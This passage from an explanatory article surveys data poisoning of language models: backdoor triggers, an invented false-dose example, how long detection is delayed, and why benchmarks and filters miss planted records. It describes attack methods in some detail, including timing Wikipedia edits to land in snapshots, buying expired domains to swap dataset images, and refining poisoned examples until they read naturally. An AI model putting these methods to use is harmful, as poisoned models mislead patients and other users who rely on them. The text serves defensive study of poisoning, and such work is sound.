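# Poisoned Training Data: Late Detection, Persistent Errors and the Case for Full Retraining

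## What is a poisoned dataset, and what would it mean to clean a model trained on one?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters or plants records in a machine-learning model's training data to change what the model does once people use it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), traces the method to 2006, when researchers showed that doctored network traffic could mislead a program that writes signatures for computer worms. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are much more exposed because their developers train them on more public web text than any team could read.

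Bad records also get in by accident. Either way, developers often learn of them only after they have trained and released the model. Deleting the records then repairs the dataset but doesn't change the model, which has already learned from them.

### How documents become weights

A trained language model is, in practical terms, a file of numbers. The numbers are its weights, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as the strengths of the connections between the model's simple processing units. A large model has billions of them. They start out random, and training repeats one small operation a vast number of times: the training program draws a batch of text, compares the model's predictions of each next word with the real text, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols,

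$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla \ell(w_t; B_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the set of all weights after $t$ steps, $B_t$ is the batch, $\ell$ is the loss (the measure of error), $\nabla \ell$ is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small constant.

Developers train a model in stages. The first stage, pretraining, uses billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model" with broad knowledge. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant or agent. It includes supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Both adjust the base model's weights further. Poison can enter at either stage,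 since post-training may also use material from many outside contributors, but most of the unvetted web text enters during pretraining.

The finished file has no entry for a given document, partly because it lacks the room. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which contain no pattern to learn, so the models could predict them only by memorising them. The models could hold about 3.6 bits per weight. A recent model that they cite has 8 billion weights and learned from 15 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). If the figure carries over to that size, which is several times larger than anything they trained, the whole file has room for about 0.002 bits per token. This is an average, so a model may still memorise particular passages, but most of what it learns from its corpus has to be patterns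 that many documents share.

The harder obstacle is that every update reflects all the updates before it, as Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning*. In the formula above, the shift at each step depends on the current weights, and so on every earlier batch. If a developer logged the exact shift that one bad document caused and subtracted it at the end of training, the final weights would still include all the later shifts, each computed from weights the document had already changed. Training a clean model and comparing the two sets of weights number by number wouldn't help either, because training draws its batches at random, and even two runs on identical clean data end with different weights.

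### A false dose, from publication to discovery

The correct dose of orvalin, a drug invented for this example, is 5 mg a day. In January somebody publishes 250 web pages that give the dose as 50 mg. Some look like patient leaflets, others like forum answers or study abstracts, and no two are worded the same.

In March a developer's crawler copies the 250 pages into a corpus of 100 million documents, where they are one document in 400,000. The developer's filters remove duplicates and obvious junk, but the pages are neither, so they stay. Pretraining begins in June, and each time one of the pages appears in a batch, the weights shift slightly towards producing "50 mg". Post-training follows in the autumn, and none of its examples concern orvalin. The developer releases the model in December.

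The following August, a pharmacist asks the model about orvalin and reports the answer. The detection delay, the time from the entry of bad data to its discovery, is nineteen months counted from publication or seventeen counted from collection. By now the original pages may have disappeared from the web, but the copies are still in the corpus and their effect on the weights remains.

These dates are made up, and so is the assumption that 250 pages would be enough to change this particular answer. The number 250 comes from experiments in which that many documents were enough to plant one simple kind of backdoor.

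### Kinds of bad data

Orvalin's false dose is one kind of bad training data, and who is likely to notice the problem depends on the kind.

Some poison lowers a model's overall accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, since it can make a system useless, while other writers call it "indiscriminate" poisoning. In an early example, attackers wrote spam full of words from ordinary emails, and a spam filter trained on it began to block legitimate mail. Such damage usually shows up in the performance figures that developers already monitor.

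Targeted poisoning makes a model fail on a few chosen inputs without reducing its overall performance. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) treat preserving accuracy on all other inputs as part of the attacker's goal. An attacker might want a wrong answer to a single question, such as whether orvalin is safe in pregnancy, and correct answers to all other questions about the drug. That one error would hardly change the model's average score over thousands of test questions.

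A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a certain input, the trigger, is present. In the first published case, from 2017, the trigger was a small patch in the corner of an image. The classifier worked normally unless the patch was present, in which case it gave the attacker's label. Triggers for language models have become less conspicuous. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, list single words, long text templates, themes and cues in another language, and suggest treating a trigger as a pattern of conditions instead of a fixed string. A model with a backdoor would give every pharmacist the correct 5 mg dose of orvalin unless the prompt mentioned one particular hospital. A tester who did not know the trigger could ask many questions about orvalin and find nothing wrong.

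The 250 pages in the example need no trigger, because they contain plain false claims that the model learns the same way it learns true ones. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied a real claim of this type, from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20. The posts reported more than 180 arrests for arson in New South Wales. According to the police, 183 people had faced some form of legal action, including 24 who were charged over deliberately lit fires. A model trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers about the fires, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training and 3 of 36 after training on corrected versions of the posts. Ten of the twelve prompts did not mention arson, and 13 of the 15 assertions came in answers to those ten.

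These categories overlap. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) treats backdoors as a subset of targeted poisoning. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the division into targeted and untargeted attacks itself comes from classifiers, which choose one label for each input, and does not cover every case in which the output is text. In the Orvalin example, the false dose sounds targeted because it concerns a single fact, yet it could turn up in a discharge letter, a summary or a dosing table, and nobody chose those inputs in advance.

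All of this is poison in the strict sense, because someone planted it to change what a model learns. Contamination is unwanted material that nobody planted to do harm. Suppose a scanner had dropped the decimal point from "5.0 mg" in an old leaflet and 250 websites had copied the result. Training on those pages would shift the weights in the same way as training on identical text planted by an attacker. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) covers the repair of both kinds of error. Workers who label images may systematically confuse two classes because they misread the instructions, or an attacker may swap the same labels on purpose. Intent matters more when searching for the bad records, because an attacker has a reason to disguise them.

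Researchers use the phrase "data contamination" in two narrower senses. It can mean that test questions have leaked into the training data, so a model's test score overstates its ability. It can also mean that AI-written text has mixed with text written by people. Neither has to involve a false statement or an attacker.

### The dataset, the model and the lookup source

When the pharmacist's report arrives, the developer could set out to clean any of three things.

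Cleaning the dataset means finding the 250 pages among 100 million and deleting them. This protects models trained on the corpus afterward, but it does not change the model already in use.

Cleaning the model means changing its weights so that the false dose no longer affects its output. This is the difficult part, and it may require a full retrain.

Correcting a source that a chatbot consults is different from cleaning its model. Many chatbots search a database or the web while they answer and add the text they find to the model's input, and the model composes a reply from it. This is called retrieval-augmented generation. If the 50 mg came from a page the chatbot had just fetched, correcting or blocking that page corrects the next answer without retraining. Li and colleagues exclude from their survey any attack that works only through prompts or retrieved text, because it changes no weights.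 In November 2020, Amazon opened an inquiry after its voice assistant Alexa gave antisemitic and anti-Muslim answers drawn from misleading websites. Tian and Rizoiu classify the incident as a failure in the choice of sources.

Both failures give the user a wrong answer. A developer can often tell them apart by turning off the lookup and asking again. If the model still answers 50 mg, the error is in the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists external databases of recent facts among the ways developers keep models up to date without repeating pretraining. Connecting such a model to a database with the right dose might well produce correct answers, but the weights would stay the same, so the old error could return wherever the lookup fails or the software does not use it.

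### What counts as clean

Researchers often discuss three ways to repair a poisoned model's weights. Retraining from scratch means training a new model, from fresh starting weights, on the data that remain after deletion. Clean fine-tuning means training the poisoned model further on data without poison, which may state the correct dose or never mention orvalin. Unlearning means changing the trained model so that it behaves as if certain records had never been in its training data. Researchers use this last term loosely. Vassilev and colleagues call retraining "exact" unlearning, whether it starts from scratch or from a checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved partway through training), and call direct adjustment of the existing weights "approximate" unlearning. From here on, "unlearning" alone means the approximate kind.

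We can judge all of these repairs by the definition of unlearning, which is that the model should behave as if the bad records had never been there. Bourtoule and colleagues give this a strict mathematical form. Because training is random, they compare distributions of models rather than particular sets of weights. Unlearning succeeds when training on everything and then unlearning the unwanted records produces the same distribution of models as training without those records. They had privacy law in mind, and they say that poisoning demands far less. A patient who withdraws her records may want proof that no trace of them remains, while a developer whose model has learned a false dose wants to remove the harm it causes.

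Goel and colleagues offer a version for that purpose, which measures accuracy both on the inputs that the bad data affected and on everything else, so that a repair cannot pass if it wrecks the rest of the model. Both results are compared with those of a model retrained without any of the bad records. For orvalin, that model would be trained on the other 99,999,750 documents. It might answer 5 mg, or it might have no answer if the drug is obscure enough. So a repaired model that refuses every question about orvalin has not necessarily met the standard. Pawelczyk and colleagues warn against a related shortcut, checking how badly the repaired model does on the deleted records, because a model can do badly on them for unrelated reasons and still carry their influence.

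The yardstick assumes that somebody has found all the bad records. Goel and colleagues think this unrealistic for web-scale data and define the identified fraction,

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{bad records found}}{\text{all bad records}}$$

If the developer finds 200 of the 250 pages, $\alpha$ is 0.8, and 50 pages of residual poison stay in the corpus. A new model trained from scratch on that corpus learns from those 50 pages. Retraining reproduces the yardstick only when $\alpha = 1$. In practice, a developer cannot calculate $\alpha$ from the data, because the denominator includes the pages nobody has found.

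It also matters how much behaviour is tested. Asking the model for the dose of orvalin is the obvious check, but Tian and Rizoiu have evidence that a check like this can miss a good deal. They taught models false capital cities, then had each model answer a series of yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight city cards. In one set of runs, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases when the researchers tested the fact directly. The facts that passed this direct test accounted for 26 of the 63 picks that changed from the true to the false capital in the smaller model, and for 12 of 18 in the larger. Chance differences between two truthfully trained models produced about 3 and 1.5 such changes. In the bushfire study, only 7 of the 15 answers that asserted arson arrests gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed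 more than half of them.

The training in these experiments was far more concentrated than in the orvalin case. The bushfire passages made up 1.76% of the training text, and the results varied a lot between runs (5, 2 and 8 of 12 answers). We cannot estimate from them how strongly 250 pages in 100 million would affect a model, but they are a good reason to test a repaired model on discharge letters and dosing schedules as well, where the dose matters and nobody asks for it outright.

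## How long does poisoned data go unnoticed, and why?

Nobody can start on any of these repairs until someone notices that the model is wrong. In the orvalin example this took nineteen months, made up of four separate waits:

$$D = (t_{\text{collect}} - t_{\text{entry}}) + (t_{\text{train}} - t_{\text{collect}}) + (t_{\text{release}} - t_{\text{train}}) + (t_{\text{discover}} - t_{\text{release}})$$

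The false pages were on the web for two months and in the corpus for three. Training and testing took six months, and the model was in use for another eight months before the pharmacist's report.

The later the poisoned pages are discovered, the more work the repair takes. If the developer finds them before pretraining begins in June, it can delete them and the model never learns from them. Once the model has trained on the pages, its weights have changed too, and after the release in December, people are acting on its answers.

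The pages also become harder to spot once they leave the open web. While a page is online, any reader who knows the right dose can object to it. Once it is in the corpus, only the developer's staff can look for it. If they read 10,000 documents drawn at random from the 100 million, they have about a 2.5% chance of seeing even one of the 250 pages. After the model is released, outsiders can see its answers but usually not the data behind them.

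### Corrections that miss the copy

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of the bad edits that volunteers on the English Wikipedia undo, about half last less than five minutes and about 90% less than a day. It also explains why such quick corrections may still fail to protect a model.

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots, which developers use as training data. For the English edition, the snapshot software starts a new one on the 1st and 20th of each month. English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the words in the training set of BERT, an early language model, and 1.5% of the Pile, a large public collection of training text. If a false edit is live when the software reaches the article, it goes into the snapshot and stays there permanently, even if an editor undoes it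 on the site ten minutes later. Carlini and colleagues call exploiting this a frontrunning attack.

The attacker has to know when the software will reach a particular article, and this turns out to be easy to predict. Several copies of the program run in parallel, each working through its own share of the articles in numerical order, and the whole job takes nearly a day. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the starting time. Because the speed hardly changes from one snapshot to the next, an article comes up at about the same point in the run each time:

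$$t_i \approx t_0 + (t_{i,\text{prev}} - t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here $t_i$ is the time at which the software copies article $i$, $t_0$ is the start of the run, and "prev" marks the same times in the previous run. Wikipedia doesn't publish $t_{i,\text{prev}}$, but it publishes the exact time of every edit. The researchers checked which edits made it into the last snapshot and which came too late, and from this worked out when the software had copied each article, to within 27 minutes on average. Most of their predictions for the next snapshot were right to within about 30 minutes. They added the two errors and concluded that an attacker could place an edit within an hour of the right moment, on average. About 32% of reversions take longer than an hour.

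An edit can fail in two ways, by coming after the software has already copied the article or by coming so early that somebody undoes it first. The researchers combined the two risks in one estimate of the share of edits that would get through:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D}\Bigl(1 - p_{\text{rev}}(\hat t_i + a;\, t_i^{\text{high}})\Bigr)\Bigl(1 - \mathbb{1}\bigl[\hat t_i + a > t_i^{\text{low}}\bigr]\Bigr)$$

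$D$ is now the set of articles, $\hat t_i$ is the predicted copying time, and $a$ is a shift the attacker chooses to edit slightly earlier or later than predicted. The first bracket is the chance that the edit survives until the latest time the software might reach the article. The second is zero if the edit comes after the earliest time the software might arrive, and one otherwise. With the best choice of $a$, the result is 0.065, so an attacker could get false edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. In 35 other languages the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

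Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves and inferred the reversion times from the comments that editors leave. They also acknowledge that nobody is likely to falsify 6.5% of Wikipedia, because its administrators block addresses that make floods of edits. But an attacker who wants a model to give the wrong dose of one drug needs to falsify very few articles, and can try again at the next snapshot.

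If Wikipedia held each snapshot for a day and applied the corrections that trusted editors made in the meantime, it would catch about 90% of the bad edits that editors eventually undo. Articles with few readers would still be exposed, because their errors take longer to find. The researchers told Wikimedia about the problem before they published.

### Web addresses with new owners

Image datasets have a different weakness. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, their publishers often distribute a list of web addresses with captions instead of the pictures. Each developer downloads the pictures from those addresses, sometimes years later. If a domain's registration has lapsed by then, anyone can buy the domain and put different pictures at the same addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, since the publisher and the later user see different data. The publisher's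 original checks can't catch the poison because they took place before the pictures were replaced, and inspecting the publisher's own copy would also find nothing.

An attacker can cheaply control a small part of a dataset by buying expired domains that its images are on. LAION-400M, a list of 408 million captioned images from 2021, had 0.71% of its images on expired domains when researchers checked in 2022. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough domains to control 0.01% of it, or about 40,000 images. The share on expired domains is higher in older datasets and reached 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of faces. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 30 August 2022, $1,000 would have bought the domains behind 0.1% of its images. Collecting it had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains to lapse.

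The attack only matters if people still download these old lists, so Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed domains from each dataset and recorded incoming requests for a year. They returned a "not found" message each time, so they poisoned nothing. To exclude ordinary crawlers, which also visit old addresses, they counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's images on their domains and those images made up at least half of its requests there. They still counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. People downloaded Conceptual Captions, a set of 3.3 million images from 2018, at least 29 times a month.

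To test whether so few images could do damage, they replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, in a private copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures to text. An attacker who owns a domain cannot alter the captions, which are part of the published list, so they chose addresses whose captions already suited their purpose. In one test, they tried to make the model mislabel a chosen picture and succeeded 60% of the time. In another, they tried to make a safety filter classify a chosen picture as obscene and succeeded more than 90% of the time.

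To check whether anyone had already done this, Carlini and colleagues looked for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In Conceptual Captions, they found one such domain among those with more than ten images. A speculator had bought it, and every request for an image returned an advertisement. This is contamination rather than deliberate poisoning, since the speculator presumably wanted only advertising income, but a model trained on a fresh download would still have learned to connect the old captions with advertisements.

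They found no sign of an attack on LAION-400M, but they searched it less thoroughly because so many of its images had changed for innocent reasons. By April 2022, about five months after the original release, 175 million images on more than four million domains differed at least slightly from the originals. The researchers examined a few thousand of those domains, including the 700 with the most changed images. They could easily have missed an attack on the other domains if it was as small as their own, which affected 1,000 images. When they wrote in 2023, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, but this is weak evidence that none had happened, because such an attack would be hard to detect.

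Innocent changes to images also make the obvious defence wasteful. A publisher can list a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if even one bit of the file does. The downloader recomputes the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. Six of the datasets in the study adopted hashes after the researchers contacted their maintainers. But of the 3.3 million images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched the originals. Website owners had resized, cropped or re-encoded many of the other 1.8 million. A developer who requires matching hashes loses all 1.8 million in order to exclude a handful of poisoned images.

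Text from the wider web doesn't even have an original to compare it with. Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that publishes copies of billions of web pages, has no editors who undo bad changes, and a page may change completely between two visits for legitimate reasons. Common Crawl's archive is larger than 9.5 petabytes (9.5 million gigabytes) and supplied over 80% of the tokens for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, according to Mozilla Foundation's *How Common Crawl Data Infrastructure Shaped the Battle Royale over Generative AI*.

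### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

One accidental error probably reached GPT-3 through that archive, and researchers have dated most of its history. The error is the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", which sounds technical but means nothing. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*, a journal printed in two columns. The software that later digitised the papers read across the gap between the columns and joined "vegetative" on the left to "electron" on the right.

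The phrase then appeared in the English abstracts and captions of two Iranian papers, in 2017 and 2019, probably through a separate mistake for "scanning electron microscopy", a common laboratory method. The Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

To find out which language models had learned the phrase, Snoswell and colleagues gave them passages from the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. In a version of GPT-3.5, the 17 most likely continuations all contained the phrase, and they were 2.2 times as likely as the best alternative. Witzenberger told Freethink, in *AI thinks "vegetative electron microscopy" is real*, that the difference between the generations shows roughly when the error entered the training data. The researchers then compared what is publicly known about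 the models' training data and concluded that the phrase most likely came in through Common Crawl.

This is good evidence that GPT-3 had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence of when the phrase entered the training data. GPT-2 and BERT are far smaller than GPT-3, so they might have been trained on the phrase without retaining it. The test also gave each model the text that originally surrounded the error. A scientist who asks an everyday question about microscopes is less likely to get the phrase in reply.

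A Russian chemist who looks for fraudulent research, rather than anyone testing a model, first noticed the odd wording in a since-retracted paper, according to a report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. By then the phrase was in nearly two dozen papers. One, from 2024, had an editor at the publisher Elsevier as its senior author. Even after an expert had pointed to the error in print, Elsevier at first said it was "content" with the wording, and only later issued a correction.

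Retraction Watch's *Seven years after ‘noncompliance’ finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025) also includes a rival explanation for the papers. A language model may have picked up the phrase from a scanned 1959 article and produced it in machine-written text, which a network of fraudsters then copied. This is unlikely for the 2017 and 2019 papers, which appeared before GPT-3, when the available models did not produce the phrase. It could explain part of the increase in the 2020s. If it does, the model's error was creating new bad records for later crawls to collect before anyone knew about it.

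Nobody found the error in a model until about eight years after the 2017 paper and about five years after GPT-3's release. By then, newer models had learned it too. In April 2025, Snoswell and colleagues found it in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5. Anthropic did not build Claude from OpenAI's weights, so the most likely common cause is web text that both companies used. A developer who trains a new model from scratch can therefore get the same error if the bad text is still in the corpus. Removing that text by keyword would also remove every article that explains the mistake.

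### Is it 6 to 12 months in a hospital?

For deliberate poisoning, one analysis estimates a much shorter delay than the eight years for the microscopy phrase. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Healthcare AI Architectures*, put the time to detection at "6 to 12 months or never". They reviewed 41 security studies, many of which show that an attack is feasible, and built eight hypothetical scenarios of attacks on medical AI, but did not measure the delay. The preprint's abstract presents the figure as something the analysis demonstrates. The journal version, *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (2026), instead uses "We estimate", and a note to its table of scenarios describes them as projections, not documented incidents.

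Only two of the eight scenarios have an estimated delay of 6 to 12 months. In one, an insider adds poisoned X-rays so that a model misses pneumonia in certain groups of patients. In the other, someone gives a clinical chatbot false feedback until it favours particular medicines. A rigged operating-room schedule would be detected after 3 to 6 months, and the other five attacks after more than a year. The estimate for a system that allocates donor organs is 3 to 5 years, because there are few patients and their outcomes are slow to appear. The authors have medium confidence in five of the scenarios and low confidence in three. When they projected the harm to patients in the preprint, they assumed a different delay, 12 to 24 months.

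Abtahi and colleagues' reasons for expecting a long delay are more persuasive than the numbers. For example, the X-ray model might begin to miss disease in one ethnic group. Hospitals already know that this group gets worse care on average, so a doctor who notices the pattern can already explain it and has no reason to suspect the training data. Confirming such a suspicion would mean comparing many patients, perhaps across several hospitals, and privacy law restricts such comparisons. In their most elaborate scenario, a group of people make appointments and tell doctors invented medical histories. Software that writes up the visits enters these histories into the records, and other medical AI later trains on them. Nobody has broken into any system and each record looks genuine, so the researchers think a hospital might never find out.

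The table sets these estimates beside the observed cases. An entry of "unknown" means that the sources give no date.

| Case | Entry to collection | Collection to training | Training to release | Release to discovery | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False dose of orvalin | 2 months | 3 months | 6 months | 8 months | Invented example |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" in GPT-3 | At most about 3 years from the 2017 paper | Unknown | Unknown | About 5 years (2020 to 2025) | Observed contamination (Snoswell and colleagues) |
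| Advertisements in place of images in Conceptual Captions | None: they replace the images in any new download | Differs by user | Unknown | Researchers found them within 5 years of the dataset's release in 2018; no model traced | Observed contamination (Carlini and colleagues) |
| Wikipedia edit timed to a snapshot | About an hour or less | Differs by user | Differs by user | No attack carried out | Calculated from edit records (Carlini and colleagues) |
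| Eight attacks on medical AI | Not separated | Not separated | Not separated | 3 months to 5 years, or never, for detection as a whole | Expert estimate (Abtahi and colleagues) |

Two observed cases are too few for an average, and both are errors that somebody eventually found. Errors that are still undiscovered would have longer delays, but they can't be included in the table. Even so, bad data can get from the web into a dataset within an hour, while the one error researchers have traced into a released model stayed there for years. Developers test their models before and after release, which raises the question of why those tests don't find the poison.

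### Why the test scores stay the same

In 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* in *Nature Medicine*. They used a language model to write 150,000 false medical articles within 24 hours. They then replaced a small part of the Pile, which includes good-quality medical text, with these articles and trained models on the result. The experiment covered three areas of medicine, including general medicine and neurosurgery.

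In the test with the least poison, researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took 2,000 articles of about 500 tokens each. The poisoned model produced 4.8% more harmful content than one trained on the unaltered text, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the poisoned models did as well as the clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models.

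A rise of 4.8% is modest, and Alber and colleagues could see it only because they had trained a clean model for comparison. A developer who doesn't know about the poison has no such model. The developer sees only the rate of wrong answers and can't tell what it would have been without the false articles.

Poison added at a later stage is just as hard to detect from test scores. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) compares versions of GPT-4o fine-tuned on poisoned and on clean medical data. The two scored similarly on MedQA, MedMCQA and PubMedQA, three common tests of medical knowledge. Poisoned and clean versions of AI agents can also score almost alike.

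Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a test has $N$ questions, of which $k$ concern the poisoned subject, and the poison turns a fraction $p$ of those $k$ answers from right to wrong. The score then falls by

$$\Delta = \frac{p\,k}{N}$$

If one question in a 1,000-question exam is about the dose of orvalin, poison that always works lowers the model's score by 0.1 percentage points. That drop would be far too small to notice, because a model that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 1.3 points from the choice of questions alone. Most tests would have no question about orvalin, so the score wouldn't drop at all.

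A backdoor is even harder to find this way. If the trigger occurs in one prompt in 100,000, a tester who tries 10,000 ordinary prompts has a chance of $1-(1-10^{-5})^{10{,}000}$, or about 10%, of setting it off. Even then, the tester sees a single wrong answer among thousands of responses.

Medical benchmarks can also miss poisoning because many are multiple-choice, so the model only has to pick an option from a list. In the vaccine experiment, the harm was in text that the models wrote freely. A model may well choose the correct answer in an exam and still repeat a false claim when it writes a paragraph of advice, because the two tasks depend on different cues. Tian and Rizoiu found a similar gap with their false capitals.

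Poisoned data sometimes goes unnoticed because the test data is poisoned too. Developers of medical classifiers often set aside part of their own dataset for testing. If an insider has relabelled some of the X-rays, the wrong labels may be in both the training and test data, and the model then scores higher for repeating the error. Regulators are unlikely to catch this, according to Abtahi and colleagues, since the usual checks before approval measure overall accuracy and do not require simulated attacks.

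Ordinary mistakes also make poisoned data harder to notice. In one study that Artsi and colleagues describe, GPT-4 wrote discharge summaries for 100 emergency department visits. Only 33% of the summaries were free of errors, and 42% contained made-up information. A doctor who found a false dose in one of them would correct it and have no reason to suspect the training data. GPT-4 is now an old model, and a planted error should be easier to notice in a system that makes fewer mistakes of its own, provided the reader knows the right answer.

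*Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance cannot be the main sign that a medical model is safe. The review recommends that developers test directly for misinformation and compare answers with biomedical databases.

Alber and colleagues tried such a comparison after other measures failed. Neither adjustments in post-training nor retrieval-augmented generation helped with the false claims, according to Hackaday's *Examining the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Data Poisoning* (2025). The failure of retrieval is notable because one might expect a model that can look up the right answer to use it. Alber and colleagues' method compares the model's output with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and the disease it treats. The program flags any medical statement in the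 output that has no counterpart in the graph.

By the figures in Artsi and colleagues, this check had a recall of 91.9%, which is the share of harmful outputs that it caught. It had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines recall $R$ with precision $P$, the share of flagged outputs that really were harmful:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Solving for $P$ gives about 80%, so about one warning in five would be a false alarm. That share would be larger in daily use, where harmful statements should be rarer than in a test designed to find them. The check would also miss 81 out of 1,000 harmful outputs.

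This is a much better result than the benchmarks gave, and the check works without knowing what the attacker planted. But it depends on what the graph covers. A graph that links drugs to diseases but contains no doses would not help against the orvalin pages, and a new drug may not be in the graph yet. Like a lookup source, the check also leaves the false claims in the model's weights.

Abtahi and colleagues propose comparing models with each other instead. A hospital would run several models from different companies, or the current version alongside earlier ones, and doctors would review the cases where the models disagree. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. It could expose an attack on a single hospital or company, but models that learned the same error from the same web pages would agree. For example, a laboratory comparing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 on the scanned papers from the 1950s could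 have found that both produced "vegetative electron microscopy".

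## Once poisoning is suspected, can the bad records be found?

After the pharmacist's report, the developer knows that the model gives the wrong dose of orvalin, but not which of its 100 million documents caused the error. It can search the corpus for suspicious-looking documents, or it can start from the wrong answer and estimate which documents made the model more likely to give it.

Reading every record is feasible only for small datasets, such as the post-training data that companies often check by hand, according to *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024).

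### What filters look for

A filter can only separate bad documents from good ones if they differ in some measurable way. Quality filters are designed to remove bad writing and pages that aren't really prose. The filters for Dolma 3, an openly published pretraining corpus, begin with rules about page length, word length, symbols and repetition. A language detector then removes pages that are probably not in English, and a small classifier scores the rest for quality. A fluent patient leaflet with one wrong number passes all these filters because none of them checks the number. Deduplication, the removal of repeated text, also misses the orvalin pages because no two of them are worded alike.

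Other methods look for outliers in the model's internal activity. To check a suspect image classifier, a developer takes each class, such as "dog", runs all the training images with that label through the model, and records their activations, the numbers the model computes in its last layer before the answer. If some of the "dogs" are really other animals with a trigger patch, their activations may be unusual. The spectral method finds the direction in which a class's activations vary most and flags the images furthest out along it. Activation clustering sorts the activations into two groups and treats the smaller one as poison.

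Both methods depend on the poisoned images standing apart from the others, which clean-label poison may not do. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* defines clean-label poison as poison that a person would judge to be correctly labelled. In *Δ-Influence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that adds an imperceptible pattern to images and leaves their labels unchanged. In CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small training images in 100 classes, they poisoned 125 images, or 0.25%. The spectral method found 35% of these, but only about 0.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it did little better than picking images at random. In CIFAR-10, where they poisoned 500 images, it found 97% of them but flagged roughly 35,000 of the 50,000 images.

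A detector may also work against one attack and fail against another. Li and colleagues tested a detector that learns from synthetic examples of typical backdoor patterns. In CIFAR-10 it found 94% of the Witches' Brew images and 72% of those with a patch in the corner, but only 3% of those with a faint pattern spread across the whole picture. Text poses a further difficulty because web pages don't come sorted into labelled classes. The developer would have to group them first, and a false leaflet about orvalin would probably end up in the same group as the true ones.

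A language model could also check the claims in each document. It could probably correct a false dose of aspirin. But like the knowledge graph, it may not cover a new drug such as orvalin, or it may have learned the "50 mg" dose from the same 250 pages. It would also flag novels, out-of-date textbooks and articles that quote the false dose to correct it.

Attackers can use similar checks to improve their poison. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write poisoned training examples and a second model score how natural they sounded. They repeated this up to three times for each example and kept the most natural version. They added ten of these examples to 1,000 harmless ones and fine-tuned 12 models on the mixture. They wanted the models to insert a chosen kind of word, such as a year or a country, whenever they wrote a poem or story. Under the most effective settings,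 11 of the 12 models did so more than 70% of the time.

However, Sun and colleagues ran no filters on this data, so we can't tell how many of the examples a filter would have missed. The ten examples were also the only ones of their task in the training set, so a developer who sorted the data by task might have noticed them quickly. The attack's success also depended on the training method. It succeeded 43.1% of the time on average when fine-tuning adjusted only a small set of added weights, a common way to save money, and 4.7% when fine-tuning adjusted all the model's weights.

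### Planted comments in a real pipeline

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how much fluent poisoned text gets through the filters of a real corpus. They studied an attacker who posts automated comments on other people's websites. To avoid harming anyone, they simulated the attack on pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl rather than on live sites. They replaced existing comments with their own text, about 37 words long on average, and ran the pages through the software that prepares Dolma 3.

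They split the chance that a planted comment reaches the final corpus into three parts:

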